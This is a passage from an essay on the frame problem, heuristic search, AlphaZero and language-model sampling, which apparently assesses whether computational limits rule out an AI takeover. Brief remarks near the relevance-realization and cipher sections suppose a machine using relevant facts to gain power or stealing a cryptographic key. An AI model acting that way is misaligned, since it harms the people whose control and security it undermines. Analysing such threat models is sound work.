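Fodor's main argument is that no fact can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant to a belief. He compared everyday reasoning with science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. Before Newton, few people would have thought that a falling apple had anything to do with the orbit of the Moon.

Fodor contrasted this kind of reasoning with processes that use only a restricted set of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even after you have measured them, because the visual system does not use what you have learned. Fodor thought that computation could explain restricted processes. Ordinary belief has no such restriction, and he saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining it computationally.

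A computer does not have to check every fact just because any fact might matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of typing "banana" and "mandolin" into a web search engine, which finds the pages containing both words, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second. The engine has an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs, so it can search all the pages by comparing two lists, while reading hardly any of the pages themselves.

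But the person at the keyboard had already decided to look up bananas and mandolins together. Fodor's mystery is how a mind makes that decision. A search engine that tried every pair of words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have to search about five billion pairs, which would take 58 days at a thousand searches a second. A computer a million times faster would finish in five seconds, but it would still have no test of which results helped.

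Search engines partly address this problem by ranking the pages they find. One method uses the links between pages, which record what millions of people thought worth linking to. This gives a rough estimate of relevance without anyone having to define relevance in a set of rules. A program can therefore use past human judgements as a guide to relevance, although the ranking does not choose the query.

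Fodor also described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that has considered a thousand facts cannot be sure that the next one will not overturn its plan. A standard answer from work on rational decisions under limited resources is to keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the plan outweighs the delay. For a robot next to a ticking bomb, this rule sensibly favours a quick decision. But the robot cannot know how much a thought will help before having it, and if it tried to calculate this exactly, it would also have to decide when to stop calculating. It would have to rely on a rough estimate, based on how often further thought had helped in similar cases.

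### Contexts within contexts

Another way to narrow down the facts is to use the context. Minsky proposed that programs should store "frames", descriptions of typical situations that list the facts that normally matter in them. These are different from frame axioms. A program with a birthday-party frame would assume there are presents and a cake, and would ignore the wiring in the walls.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, objected that the program first has to recognise that it is at a birthday party. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he argues that this leads to a regress. To recognise the situation, the program has to pick out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on the context. It therefore needs another frame to recognise the party, a further frame to recognise when to use that one, and so on.

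A puzzle that Dennett takes from McCarthy shows how much people rely on unstated context. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter, and later objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. Most people ignore bridges and leaks because they know they are dealing with a puzzle, but looking for a bridge would be an excellent idea if six real travellers were stuck at a river.

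A program can start to recognise a context without first choosing a rule, so the regress of rules that select other rules need not be fatal. Candles on a cake could trigger the birthday frame directly, though the program would sometimes be wrong, for example when the cake was in a baker's window. The program also does not always have to recognise the context before its parts. Gryz mentions that you must already have recognised a face to see two dots in a picture as eyes. But the dots also help you to recognise the face, and a system can adjust its interpretations of the dots and the whole picture together until they fit. Dreyfus's argument is strongest against programs that decide every question of relevance with an explicit rule.

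Dreyfus thought that skilled people stop the regress by responding directly to situations. After someone has navigated a city for a while, its streets look different to them, and when a response works badly, they learn to make finer distinctions. He denied that AI researchers had built anything comparable. In the 1960s and early 1970s, they mostly worked with "micro-worlds", where the designers fixed in advance the few features that could matter. Shakey, an early robot at the Stanford Research Institute, operated in surroundings so bare that it could go through all its frame axioms.

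In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that relied on their sensors and had no internal model of the world to keep up to date. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by reacting to objects according to their role, for instance by kicking a block of ice that came close. Dreyfus saw merit in both projects but concluded that they "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, because the designers had fixed everything the systems could respond to, and the systems did not learn. His criticism of those systems was fair, but it gives no reason to think that a machine that did learn new distinctions from experience would fail in the same way.

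Dreyfus's positive account is also incomplete. He says that familiarity with the world lets people step back from a new situation and work out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he does not explain how. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical" systems respond to relevance that changes with the context. People are non-magical too, so anyone who says that people simply see what matters still has to explain the mechanism.

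### How people get by

McDermott replied to the philosophers that people do not solve the frame problem perfectly either. Beginners at chess often fail to foresee their opponent's reply, even though they have all the information they need. Dennett describes people who carefully plan how to move a piano and then get stuck at an obstacle they could easily have predicted. He suspects that people avoid disasters less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go.

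The philosopher Richard Samuels has argued that some versions of the relevance problem depend on implausible assumptions about how much people can do. If nobody considers everything that might matter, a theory of thinking does not have to explain how people could, and a machine does not have to find every relevant fact to match them.

An account of how people judge relevance has to explain why they are right so often. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon held that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they settle for good enough decisions because their time and computing power are limited. Heuristics make this possible by restricting what people consider. Fodor, and later the philosopher Sheldon Chow, objected that this neglects how people restrict their attention to the right things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia endorses the objection. A robot that considered only the last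 three facts it had learned would be very fast, but those would seldom be the facts it needed.

Fodor also argued that a mind would need a further heuristic to choose the right heuristic, and another to choose that one. This regress has the same weakness as Dreyfus's, because a cue in the situation can trigger a heuristic without anything choosing it. Chow's objection is harder to answer because it also applies to the cues. A theory of the mind still has to explain why a mind responds to cues that usually lead it to useful facts.

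Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory is an attempt to explain this. On their account, information is more relevant the more it improves someone's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. If a visitor mentions a milk allergy, the tea-maker understands the remark in a second and changes the plan. Counting the kitchen tiles would take several minutes and change nothing. People try the easiest interpretations first and stop when the result is as useful as they expected, which gives them a rough answer to Hamlet's problem.

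Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, concede that relevance theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defines it, but they think he defined it badly. A mind cannot know beforehand which information will be relevant, so they ask how it can have expectations of relevance that are not arbitrary. This question is more useful because psychologists can test possible answers to it. A sudden noise or a remark addressed to you is often worth attention, and a fact you needed yesterday is more likely than most to be useful today. A mind could come to rely on such regularities through evolution or learning, without having to foresee each case.

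Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, and Bernard Baars proposed another mechanism in 2005. It builds on Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised brain processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner's information is then sent to all the others. In Dennett's story, a process that detects dangerous objects would react to the bomb on the wagon without a central process first having to check the walls and the wheels.

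This design deals well with the slowness of checking facts one at a time, since a million processes can each check something at once. It could not have a separate process for every combination of facts, because even 1,000 facts can be combined in far too many ways. Combinations would have to emerge step by step, as one process reacted to what another had put in the workspace. The competition also has to favour the right processes. If the process that counts wheel turns signals as strongly as the one that detects bombs, the bomb detector's signal may never reach the workspace. Signal strengths amount to judgements of relevance, so a full explanation has to include what sets them.

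For a long time AI researchers entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Gryz describes the CYC project, which began in 1984 and aimed to build a database of about 100 million facts, such as that water flows downhill. As many as thirty people typed at once, but after six years they had entered just over a million facts. At that pace the project would have taken about 600 years. Gryz says that even the complete database would have been useless without a mechanism for applying the facts.

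Judgements of relevance can be learned instead of written by hand. People seem to have acquired theirs through evolution and experience. Language models acquire theirs through training, and an operation called attention works as a learned filter. This is the right kind of answer to Chow's question about where the boundary comes from. What mattered in the past is a guide to what will matter next, but it can fail in a situation unlike any before, and we cannot settle by philosophy alone how often that happens.

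### Systems that do not reason over sentences

Some of these arguments apply only to programs that reason with stored sentences. In *Classical Computational Models*, Samuels calls models "classical" if they treat thinking as the manipulation of language-like symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. He considers the frame problem a real concern for researchers who use such models, because people seem to find the relevant information without surveying all their beliefs, and many critics doubt that a classical process could do this. But computers can also run other kinds of models, including neural networks, whose knowledge is spread over a large set of numbers, so an argument against classical models does not by itself show that machines cannot be intelligent.

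The count of frame axioms and Minsky's point about unwanted theorems apply only to systems that make deductions from sentences. The R1D1 and R2D1 examples are limited in much the same way, because a system that does not derive implications one by one has no list of irrelevant ones to work through. Dreyfus's regress applies to systems that use explicit rules to recognise contexts, whatever form the rest of their knowledge takes.

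Any system that keeps a model of the world, in sentences or otherwise, can fail to update it, as in the example of the spoon in the cup. Brooks's robots avoided this by looking again, but a robot cannot sense the results of an action it has not yet taken. To predict that the bomb will come out with the wagon, it needs some kind of model.

Fodor's claim that anything may bear on anything is about the world and our interests in it, so it applies to every system, including brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think the frame problem arises for neural networks too. A network might well overlook the freezing air outside the room if its training had included nothing similar. But people also make this kind of error, and better training could make it less frequent in networks. The error would not show that machines cannot in principle find what is relevant.

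### Relevance realization

The most ambitious current version of the argument claims a difference in principle and does not depend on stored sentences. It uses relevance realization, an idea that the cognitive scientists John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards set out in 2012. They argued that categorizing things, solving problems and understanding speech all presuppose an ability to pick out what is relevant. In their view, there can be no general theory of which things are relevant, because relevant things have nothing else in common. They compared this with evolution. Biologists have no list of features that make every animal fit, since speed helps some animals and stillness helps others, but they have a theory of the process that produces fitness.

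Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards looked for a similar process in the mind. They suggested that it continually balances opposing goals, such as using what already works and exploring alternatives, or efficiency and flexibility. This proposal does not rule out machines, since balancing exploration against the use of known methods is a standard part of machine learning.

The balance can also fail in people. *Our Frame Problem*, an essay that draws on Vervaeke's work, describes information overload as a failure of the mechanisms people use to find what is relevant. If that is right, human relevance realization works better in some surroundings than in others, and is closer to a set of habits than to a general ability to see what matters.

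In 2024 the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues including Vervaeke argued that relevance realization is not computational. An algorithm, they say, works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem and the symbols. Living things inhabit a "large world" of ill-defined problems, and have to turn these into well-defined ones before they can apply any rule. Jaeger and his colleagues trace this ability to the way organisms constantly build and maintain themselves. Sugar matters to a bacterium because it will die without food. They conclude that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism comes to treat some things as relevant.

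This may be a good account of why anything matters to a living thing. A tea robot has no stake in tea and pursues it only because its designers gave it that goal. But a machine might still be very good at finding the facts relevant to a goal it was given. A chess program has nothing at stake in a game, yet it can identify which features of a position matter better than any person can.

Jaeger and his colleagues deny only that an algorithm can capture relevance realization completely. A hurricane is not an algorithm either, but computers forecast hurricanes well enough to save lives. The difference between organisms and algorithms supports the argument against a takeover only if it makes machines fail at tasks in open domains, which experiments can test. A machine that succeeded at such tasks would be no less dangerous if it were only imitating relevance realization, because picking out the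 right facts would help it gain power whether or not they mattered to it as food matters to a bacterium.

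## How heuristic search shrinks the space

AI programs have avoided exhaustive search since the 1950s. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first general-purpose examples, the General Problem Solver (GPS). It worked on any problem that a programmer could describe as a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted operations.

### Means-ends analysis

GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks out the most important difference and looks in a table for an operation that reduces it. If GPS can't use the operation yet, its next problem is to make the operation usable. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis. In the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) they illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the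 parent can telephone the shop to have one brought. The parent never considers painting the car, because paint affects none of these differences.

Suppose that on average only two of the tea robot's twenty actions would reduce the difference it is working on. It then has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ten-step plans to consider instead of ten trillion. Dividing the task also helps. If the robot knows it has to boil the water first, it can look for one five-step plan to boil the water and another to brew the tea. Even with all twenty actions available, that takes at most $2 \times 20^5$, or 6.4 million, attempts.

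Means-ends analysis does not guarantee a solution. A driver heading for a school in the east may first have to drive west to a bridge, and a program that must get closer to its goal at every step will never reach the bridge. The General Problem Solver partly allowed for this by ranking differences, so it could create a minor one to remove a major one.

People supplied the ranking, the list of possible differences and the table. For problems in logic, GPS had twelve rules for rewriting formulas, and its table showed which rules changed features such as the order of the symbols. Its designers thought a program could easily work out the table by comparing the two sides of each rule, but somebody would still have had to tell the program which kinds of difference to look for.

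### A*

The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") finds the cheapest route through a network, and it does come with a guarantee. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it at the institute that built the robot Shakey. For each place *n* that the search has reached, A* calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

Here *g* is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h* is an estimate of the distance from *n* to the goal. Their sum, *f*, estimates the length of the whole route through *n*. The program always explores the place with the lowest *f* next, and it stops when that place is the goal.

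Suppose a 30 km road leads from the start to Ashby and a 20 km road leads from the start to Barton. In a straight line, Ashby is 60 km from the goal and Barton is 100 km. Ashby therefore has an *f* of 90 and Barton an *f* of 120. The program explores Ashby first and finds a winding 80 km road from there to the goal, which makes the whole route 110 km long. It can now stop without looking at any roads out of Barton, because any route through Barton must be at least 120 km long.

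This reasoning holds as long as *h* never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no road can be shorter. If someone had wrongly entered Ashby as 100 km from the goal, its *f* would have been 130, and the program would have explored Barton first. If it had then found a 105 km road from Barton to the goal, it would have stopped with a 125 km route and missed the 110 km one.

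Setting *h* to zero everywhere also meets the condition, but then the program has no information about where the goal is and searches outwards in all directions. Better estimates rule out more places. Hart and colleagues also proved, under a mild assumption about the estimates, that A* explores the fewest places needed to guarantee the shortest route. But when nobody knows a good estimate for a puzzle, the number of positions A* has to explore usually still grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

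### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program looks a fixed number of turns ahead, scores each resulting position and assumes that both sides will choose their best moves. Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the 1950s, skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found that its first move leads to an even game. It then finds that, after a second move, the opponent could take the program's queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without looking at the other 34 replies, since none of them could make that move better than the first.

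Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's formula for the best case, in which the program always tries the best move first. If *d* is even, the number of final positions it has to score falls from $b^d$ to

$$2b^{d/2} - 1.$$

With *b* = 35 and *d* = 8, exhaustive search would score $35^8$ positions, or about $2.3 \times 10^{12}$. Alpha-beta needs to score only $2 \times 35^4 - 1 = 3{,}001{,}249$. At a million positions a second, this would cut the search time from 26 days to three seconds.

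The exponent halves because the program has to consider every option on only half the turns. To show that a player can achieve at least a certain score, it examines one good move on each of that player's turns and every reply on each of the opponent's. With four turns each, that means examining $35^4$ positions. Showing that the opponent can prevent a higher score takes another $35^4$, and the two sets have one position in common.

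The computer scientist Arnold Griffith pointed out that a program could reach the best case only if it already knew the best move in every position, and then it would hardly need to search. In practice, rough guesses work nearly as well. Programs try captures first, because a capture often refutes a bad move, and they reuse the best moves from a shallower search. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) list four chess programs that reportedly searched only 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum. In their tests of chess, draughts and Othello programs, when a position could be pruned, the first move tried was usually enough to end the search there. They warn that results from searches an odd number of turns deep make programs look more efficient than they are.

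Even the best case is exponential. Its effective branching factor is about 5.9, the square root of 35, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds 3.9 turns instead of 1.9.

Alpha-beta gives the same answer as exhaustive search to the same depth, but that answer depends on estimated scores for the positions where the search stops. Marsland shows a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting pawns in the way. A program that searches eight turns ahead might calculate that Black can save the queen by giving up four pawns, because the delay pushes the queen's capture beyond the eighth turn.

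### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), written after two months of reading and discussion with researchers, blamed many of the field's disappointments on "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". Programs that tried to prove theorems by general logical methods had gained little from faster computers, because the explosion quickly cancelled out the extra speed. Learning to recognise spoken words seemed feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

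Lighthill argued that the successful programs relied on knowledge that people had supplied about a narrow problem. DENDRAL could infer the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments because its designers had studied the chemistry in great detail. Chess programs played like experienced amateurs because people had written their scoring functions. "The intelligence contribution is human", Lighthill wrote, while the computer offered speed and reliability. Route-finding programs likewise needed human estimates of the distance from each point to the goal, the *h* in A*. Lighthill admired Terry Winograd's program for conversing about coloured blocks on a table, but expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider subject.

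The Council published several replies in the same volume. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if computers could become intelligent through huge searches alone. He argued that it did not matter that people supplied the heuristics, since the research was about how a program could use them. He also thought that nobody could yet know whether heuristics would cope with very large stores of knowledge. Roger Needham, a computer scientist, agreed with most of Lighthill's conclusions but cited the theorem about A* as a general principle of heuristic search, though he doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

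John McCarthy, who had helped to name the frame problem, also replied, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He observed that a problem solver has to separate the relevant information from everything else it knows, "whether the solver is man or machine". Experiments with chess programs had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than scoring positions well. When a program made a mistake, it had usually failed to look at a line of play.

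These replies show that Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion did not count against guided search in general. His point about where the guidance came from was stronger, and even Sutherland conceded that "no solution is in sight" to making a program create its own heuristics. Lighthill reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, general systems that could learn to handle a large body of knowledge. He declined to speculate beyond that century, and he did not claim that programs could never create their own heuristics. The forecast held up fairly well, but it offers little support for the claim that machines will never search well enough.

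### Intelligence as a way of searching less

Newell and Simon (1976) argued in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. In their view, a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a large search, and a solver that knows enough may hardly search at all. Someone who has learned algebra solves $5x + 3 = 2x + 9$ by removing differences between the equation and the form "*x* = something", rather than by trying numbers, so the branching factor is one.

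One of Newell and Simon's examples is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover it exactly. A program could try every arrangement, but it can avoid that search by noticing that the missing corners have the same colour. The board therefore has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each, so the answer is no. But Newell and Simon acknowledged that a program might have to search for such a helpful way of seeing the problem, and that researchers knew very little about how to do that.

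Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while some programs explored a million. A master recognises about 50,000 patterns of pieces, many of which suggest a move. Newell and Simon concluded that brute force was not a promising route to good chess. They were too pessimistic, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with the help of an enormous search. But Deep Blue also used pruning and a carefully designed scoring function, and no program has ever played chess by going through every possible game.

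Guided search works only if the problem contains some pattern to guide it. Newell and Simon observed that if the solutions are scattered at random, no solver can do better than any other except by luck.

### Why hard problems are often solvable

The gap between the worst case and the typical one can be large even for a simple task. Quicksort, a popular method for putting a list in order, picks an item, puts everything smaller before it and everything larger after it, and then sorts both parts the same way. If it always picks the smallest item, sorting a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons. It usually takes about 25 million. Merge sort has a much better worst case, but as *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out, Quicksort is usually faster. A program that picks items at random is very unlikely to meet the worst case, whatever order the list was in.

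Sorting is tractable even in the worst case, but NP-hard problems can show a similar gap. A SAT solver, a program for 3-SAT and similar problems, sets one variable, works out what follows and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, a modern solver records a new condition that rules out the combination that caused it. With 100 variables, a condition that two of them cannot both be true eliminates $2^{98}$ rows of the truth table, a quarter of the total, in one step.

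Engineers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and software checking. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, planning problems in this form can have millions of variables and conditions. Solvers can handle these because practical problems tend to have structure. The parts of a computer chip, for example, have limited connections with one another, much like Millgram's beliefs about the grocery and East Asian politics. A contradiction therefore often involves only a few of the variables.

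People can also save a lot of work by accepting an answer slightly worse than the best. A program for the travelling salesman problem can start with any tour and look for two legs that cross on the map. Reconnecting the four cities so the legs no longer cross always makes the tour shorter. A tour of 1,000 cities has about 500,000 pairs of legs to check, while the number of possible tours has more than 2,500 digits.

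Eventually no such change will help, although a better tour may still exist. The same problem arises in Bremermann's two-switch example, where changing either switch alone makes things worse. Programs can often get past this point by making a few random changes, or by restarting from another random tour and keeping the best result.

By 2007, researchers using more refined methods had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. *Complexity no Bar to AI* puts its length within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, an excess of less than 5 km in every 10,000. Researchers could tell how good the tour was without knowing the shortest one because they could calculate a lower limit on the length of any tour. One simple way is to add up the two shortest possible legs at every city and halve the total, since every tour has two legs at each city. Researchers use much tighter limits than this. If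 a tour is exactly as long as the lower limit, it must be the shortest, and the exact solution for 85,900 cities relies on a more elaborate proof of the same kind.

Theorists have proved that for some NP-hard problems, finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case. Walsh's narrower claim that heuristics have limits too is therefore correct, but we cannot infer from it which practical problems lie beyond those limits.

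### When no shortcut is known

Typical cases may be easy only because nobody has chosen them to be hard. An attacker who knows how a server sorts its data may be able to overload it by sending lists that force Quicksort into its worst case. Cryptographers design problems in which almost every case is hard for anyone without the key.

A common kind of cipher uses a 128-bit key, which has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The number of keys is only part of the difficulty, since the travelling salesman has far more possible tours. The key is hard to find because a wrong guess gives no information about how close it was. With a well-made cipher, a key with 127 correct bits produces the same sort of gibberish as one with 64. If the message became slightly more readable with each correct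 bit, a codebreaker could find the key by changing one bit at a time, in about 128 attempts.

Searching for a key is therefore close to searching for solutions scattered at random. Nobody has proved that good ciphers have no shortcut, and such a proof would show that P is not equal to NP. But many skilled people have looked for a shortcut in the standard ciphers, and it would be rash to assume that a more intelligent machine must find one. Intelligence might still help a machine get the message another way, such as by stealing the key.

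### Where the heuristics come from

Most problems outside cryptography give some sign of progress, but a program needs a heuristic that can recognise it. In early systems, people wrote these heuristics by hand. GPS used a list of differences, route-finding programs used distances, and chess programs used scores for features such as pieces and pawn structure. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned from experience how much weight to give each feature of a position, but Samuel had supplied the features.

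Heuristic search worked in closed domains, and in parts of the world that engineers had made almost as predictable. Lighthill praised an automatic landing system that was more reliable than human pilots. McCarthy replied that radio signals told the aircraft exactly where it was, and that the runway was straight and certain to be clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip would be harder, because the system would have to find the strip by sight, distinguish it from a road, and watch for cows, potholes and mud.

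An engineer could write a rule for each of these hazards, but would miss any as unexpected as the spoon in the cup. Better search does not help. If the tea robot's list of differences leaves out allergies, means-ends analysis will find a plan faster, but the plan will still bring the visitor the wrong tea. In an open domain, a program needs some way to acquire features and heuristics that its designers did not write down, such as learning them from examples.

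## How learned judgement guides search

Hand-written heuristics failed most clearly in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, so the first stone has 361 options, the second has 360 and so on. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found heuristics that worked well for Go, and the knowledge had to come from machine learning. The AI company DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on records of past games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game, but no list of features and no values for the pieces.

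### Search, play, train

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and calculates a probability for each legal move. It also estimates the result of the game as a value *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The probabilities guide which moves the search tries first, and the estimate lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

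To choose a move, the program runs hundreds of simulations or more. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At every turn along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score. In a simplified form, the score is

$$Q + P \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n},$$

where *Q* is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position and *n* is the number that took this move.

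Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 20%. After 100 simulations, 80 have tried A, with an average value of 0.1, and 15 have tried B, with an average of 0.4. A now scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.19, and B scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 10/16, or about 0.53. The search therefore tries B next, which begins to correct the network's initial weighting towards A.

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, favouring the moves that received the most simulations. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the network to reduce

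$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the result was far off. The second is large when its move probabilities **p** differ from **π**, the shares of simulations that the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the numbers inside the network, θ, from growing too large. If the search gave move B 70% of its simulations, training moves the network's probability for B from 20% towards 70%. In similar positions the improved network will give B a higher probability from the start, so the next search can begin with B and use its simulations to look further ahead.

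AlphaZero's network starts with random numbers and its first games are nonsense, but the rules still determine who won. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, at most 2.9 billion positions. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at about $10^{47}$, so AlphaZero trained on almost none of them. It could play well only because what it learned from those positions also applied to positions outside its training.

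### The match with Stockfish

Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, used alpha-beta pruning and a scoring function built from hand-written features. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

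Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, pointed out that its developers had worked hard on how it decided when to spend longer on a move, and that a fixed minute for each move made this work useless. The version of Stockfish was also a year old, and it ran on 64 threads, more than its developers had properly tested, with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in 2018 with a 1,000-game match in which Stockfish had 32 gigabytes and could manage its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

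The figures for positions per second understate how much computation AlphaZero used. Its network needed far more calculation for each position than Stockfish's scoring function did, and it ran on four specialised chips. DeepMind had also used 5,000 such chips to generate the training games. AlphaZero did much of its work once, during training, and could use the result in every later game. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for scoring positions and kept the program's fast alpha-beta search, and the combination worked well.

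### What a good guide is worth

Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, each with 35 options, only one of which is right. Blind guessing succeeds about once in $35^{20}$ tries, or roughly $10^{31}$. A guide that picks the right option half the time in effect cuts the branching factor from 35 to 2, so it succeeds about once in $2^{20}$ tries, or 1,048,576.

Small improvements in the guide have large effects because they compound with every step. A guide that is right 60% of the time succeeds about once in 27,000 tries, so improving it from 50% to 60% helps as much as having 38 times more compute. At 90%, the guide succeeds about once in eight tries.

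The number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over 200 steps, the guide that is right half the time succeeds about once in $10^{60}$ tries, and the guide that is right 90% of the time needs more than a billion. A guide that is right 99% of the time needs seven or eight. So a defender of the argument can fairly say that guided search also becomes impractical when a task is long enough and nothing reveals a mistake before the end.

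If the program can check each step before taking the next, the tries add up instead of multiplying. The guide that is right half the time then needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for all twenty steps. Even blind guessing needs only about 360 if it never repeats a wrong option. AlphaZero's value estimate is a rough check of this kind, since it shows during the game whether a line of play is going well. These calculations also include only one right path, while most practical problems have many.

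### Many attempts and a check

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The probabilities guide the writing much as AlphaZero's move probabilities guide its search. Because the draws are random, the same question can lead to different answers, so a user can ask it a thousand times and keep an answer that passes a check.

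If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%. A model that almost always fails can therefore be useful if attempts are cheap and a computer can recognise the right one. But with *p* = $10^{-12}$, a thousand attempts give a chance of one in a billion. Reaching 63% would take a trillion attempts, which would cost ten billion dollars at one cent each.

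Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), checking the fixes with each project's own tests. One model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. But the formula applies to each problem separately, and some problems have a *p* so low that hundreds of attempts hardly help. Attempts may also repeat the same misunderstanding, in which case making more of them adds little.

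Codebreaking shows how low *p* can be, since a random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability $3 \times 10^{-39}$. In late November 2026, rumours spread online that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken much of the world's encryption. Quanta Magazine reports that the company had actually found an attack on a method that isn't widely used, and that the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

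### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more inference compute (the compute a trained model uses to produce answers) on a single attempt. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The model calculates each step from the text so far, so it can use earlier results, detect a contradiction or abandon an approach. This is a search along a single sequence of steps, in which the model checks each step itself.

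In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported results for R1-Zero, a model it had trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics with a known result. During training, the model's solutions grew longer and its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Much of the rise to 71.0% came from training, so it does not measure the effect of longer solutions alone.

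Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning length better in *s1* (2025). Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which often made it check its work. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 50% to 57% (15 to 17 of 30 questions), then levelled off as they made the model continue further. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that some models even did worse on simple counting questions with distracting details when they reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning helps most when the model can tell a good step from a bad one.

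The largest public figures from 2026 concern research mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and in October released papers on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and \$100 to \$1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each of the 372 results took about 32 hours including failures, which is still a tiny amount of search.

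### Mathematics as a test case

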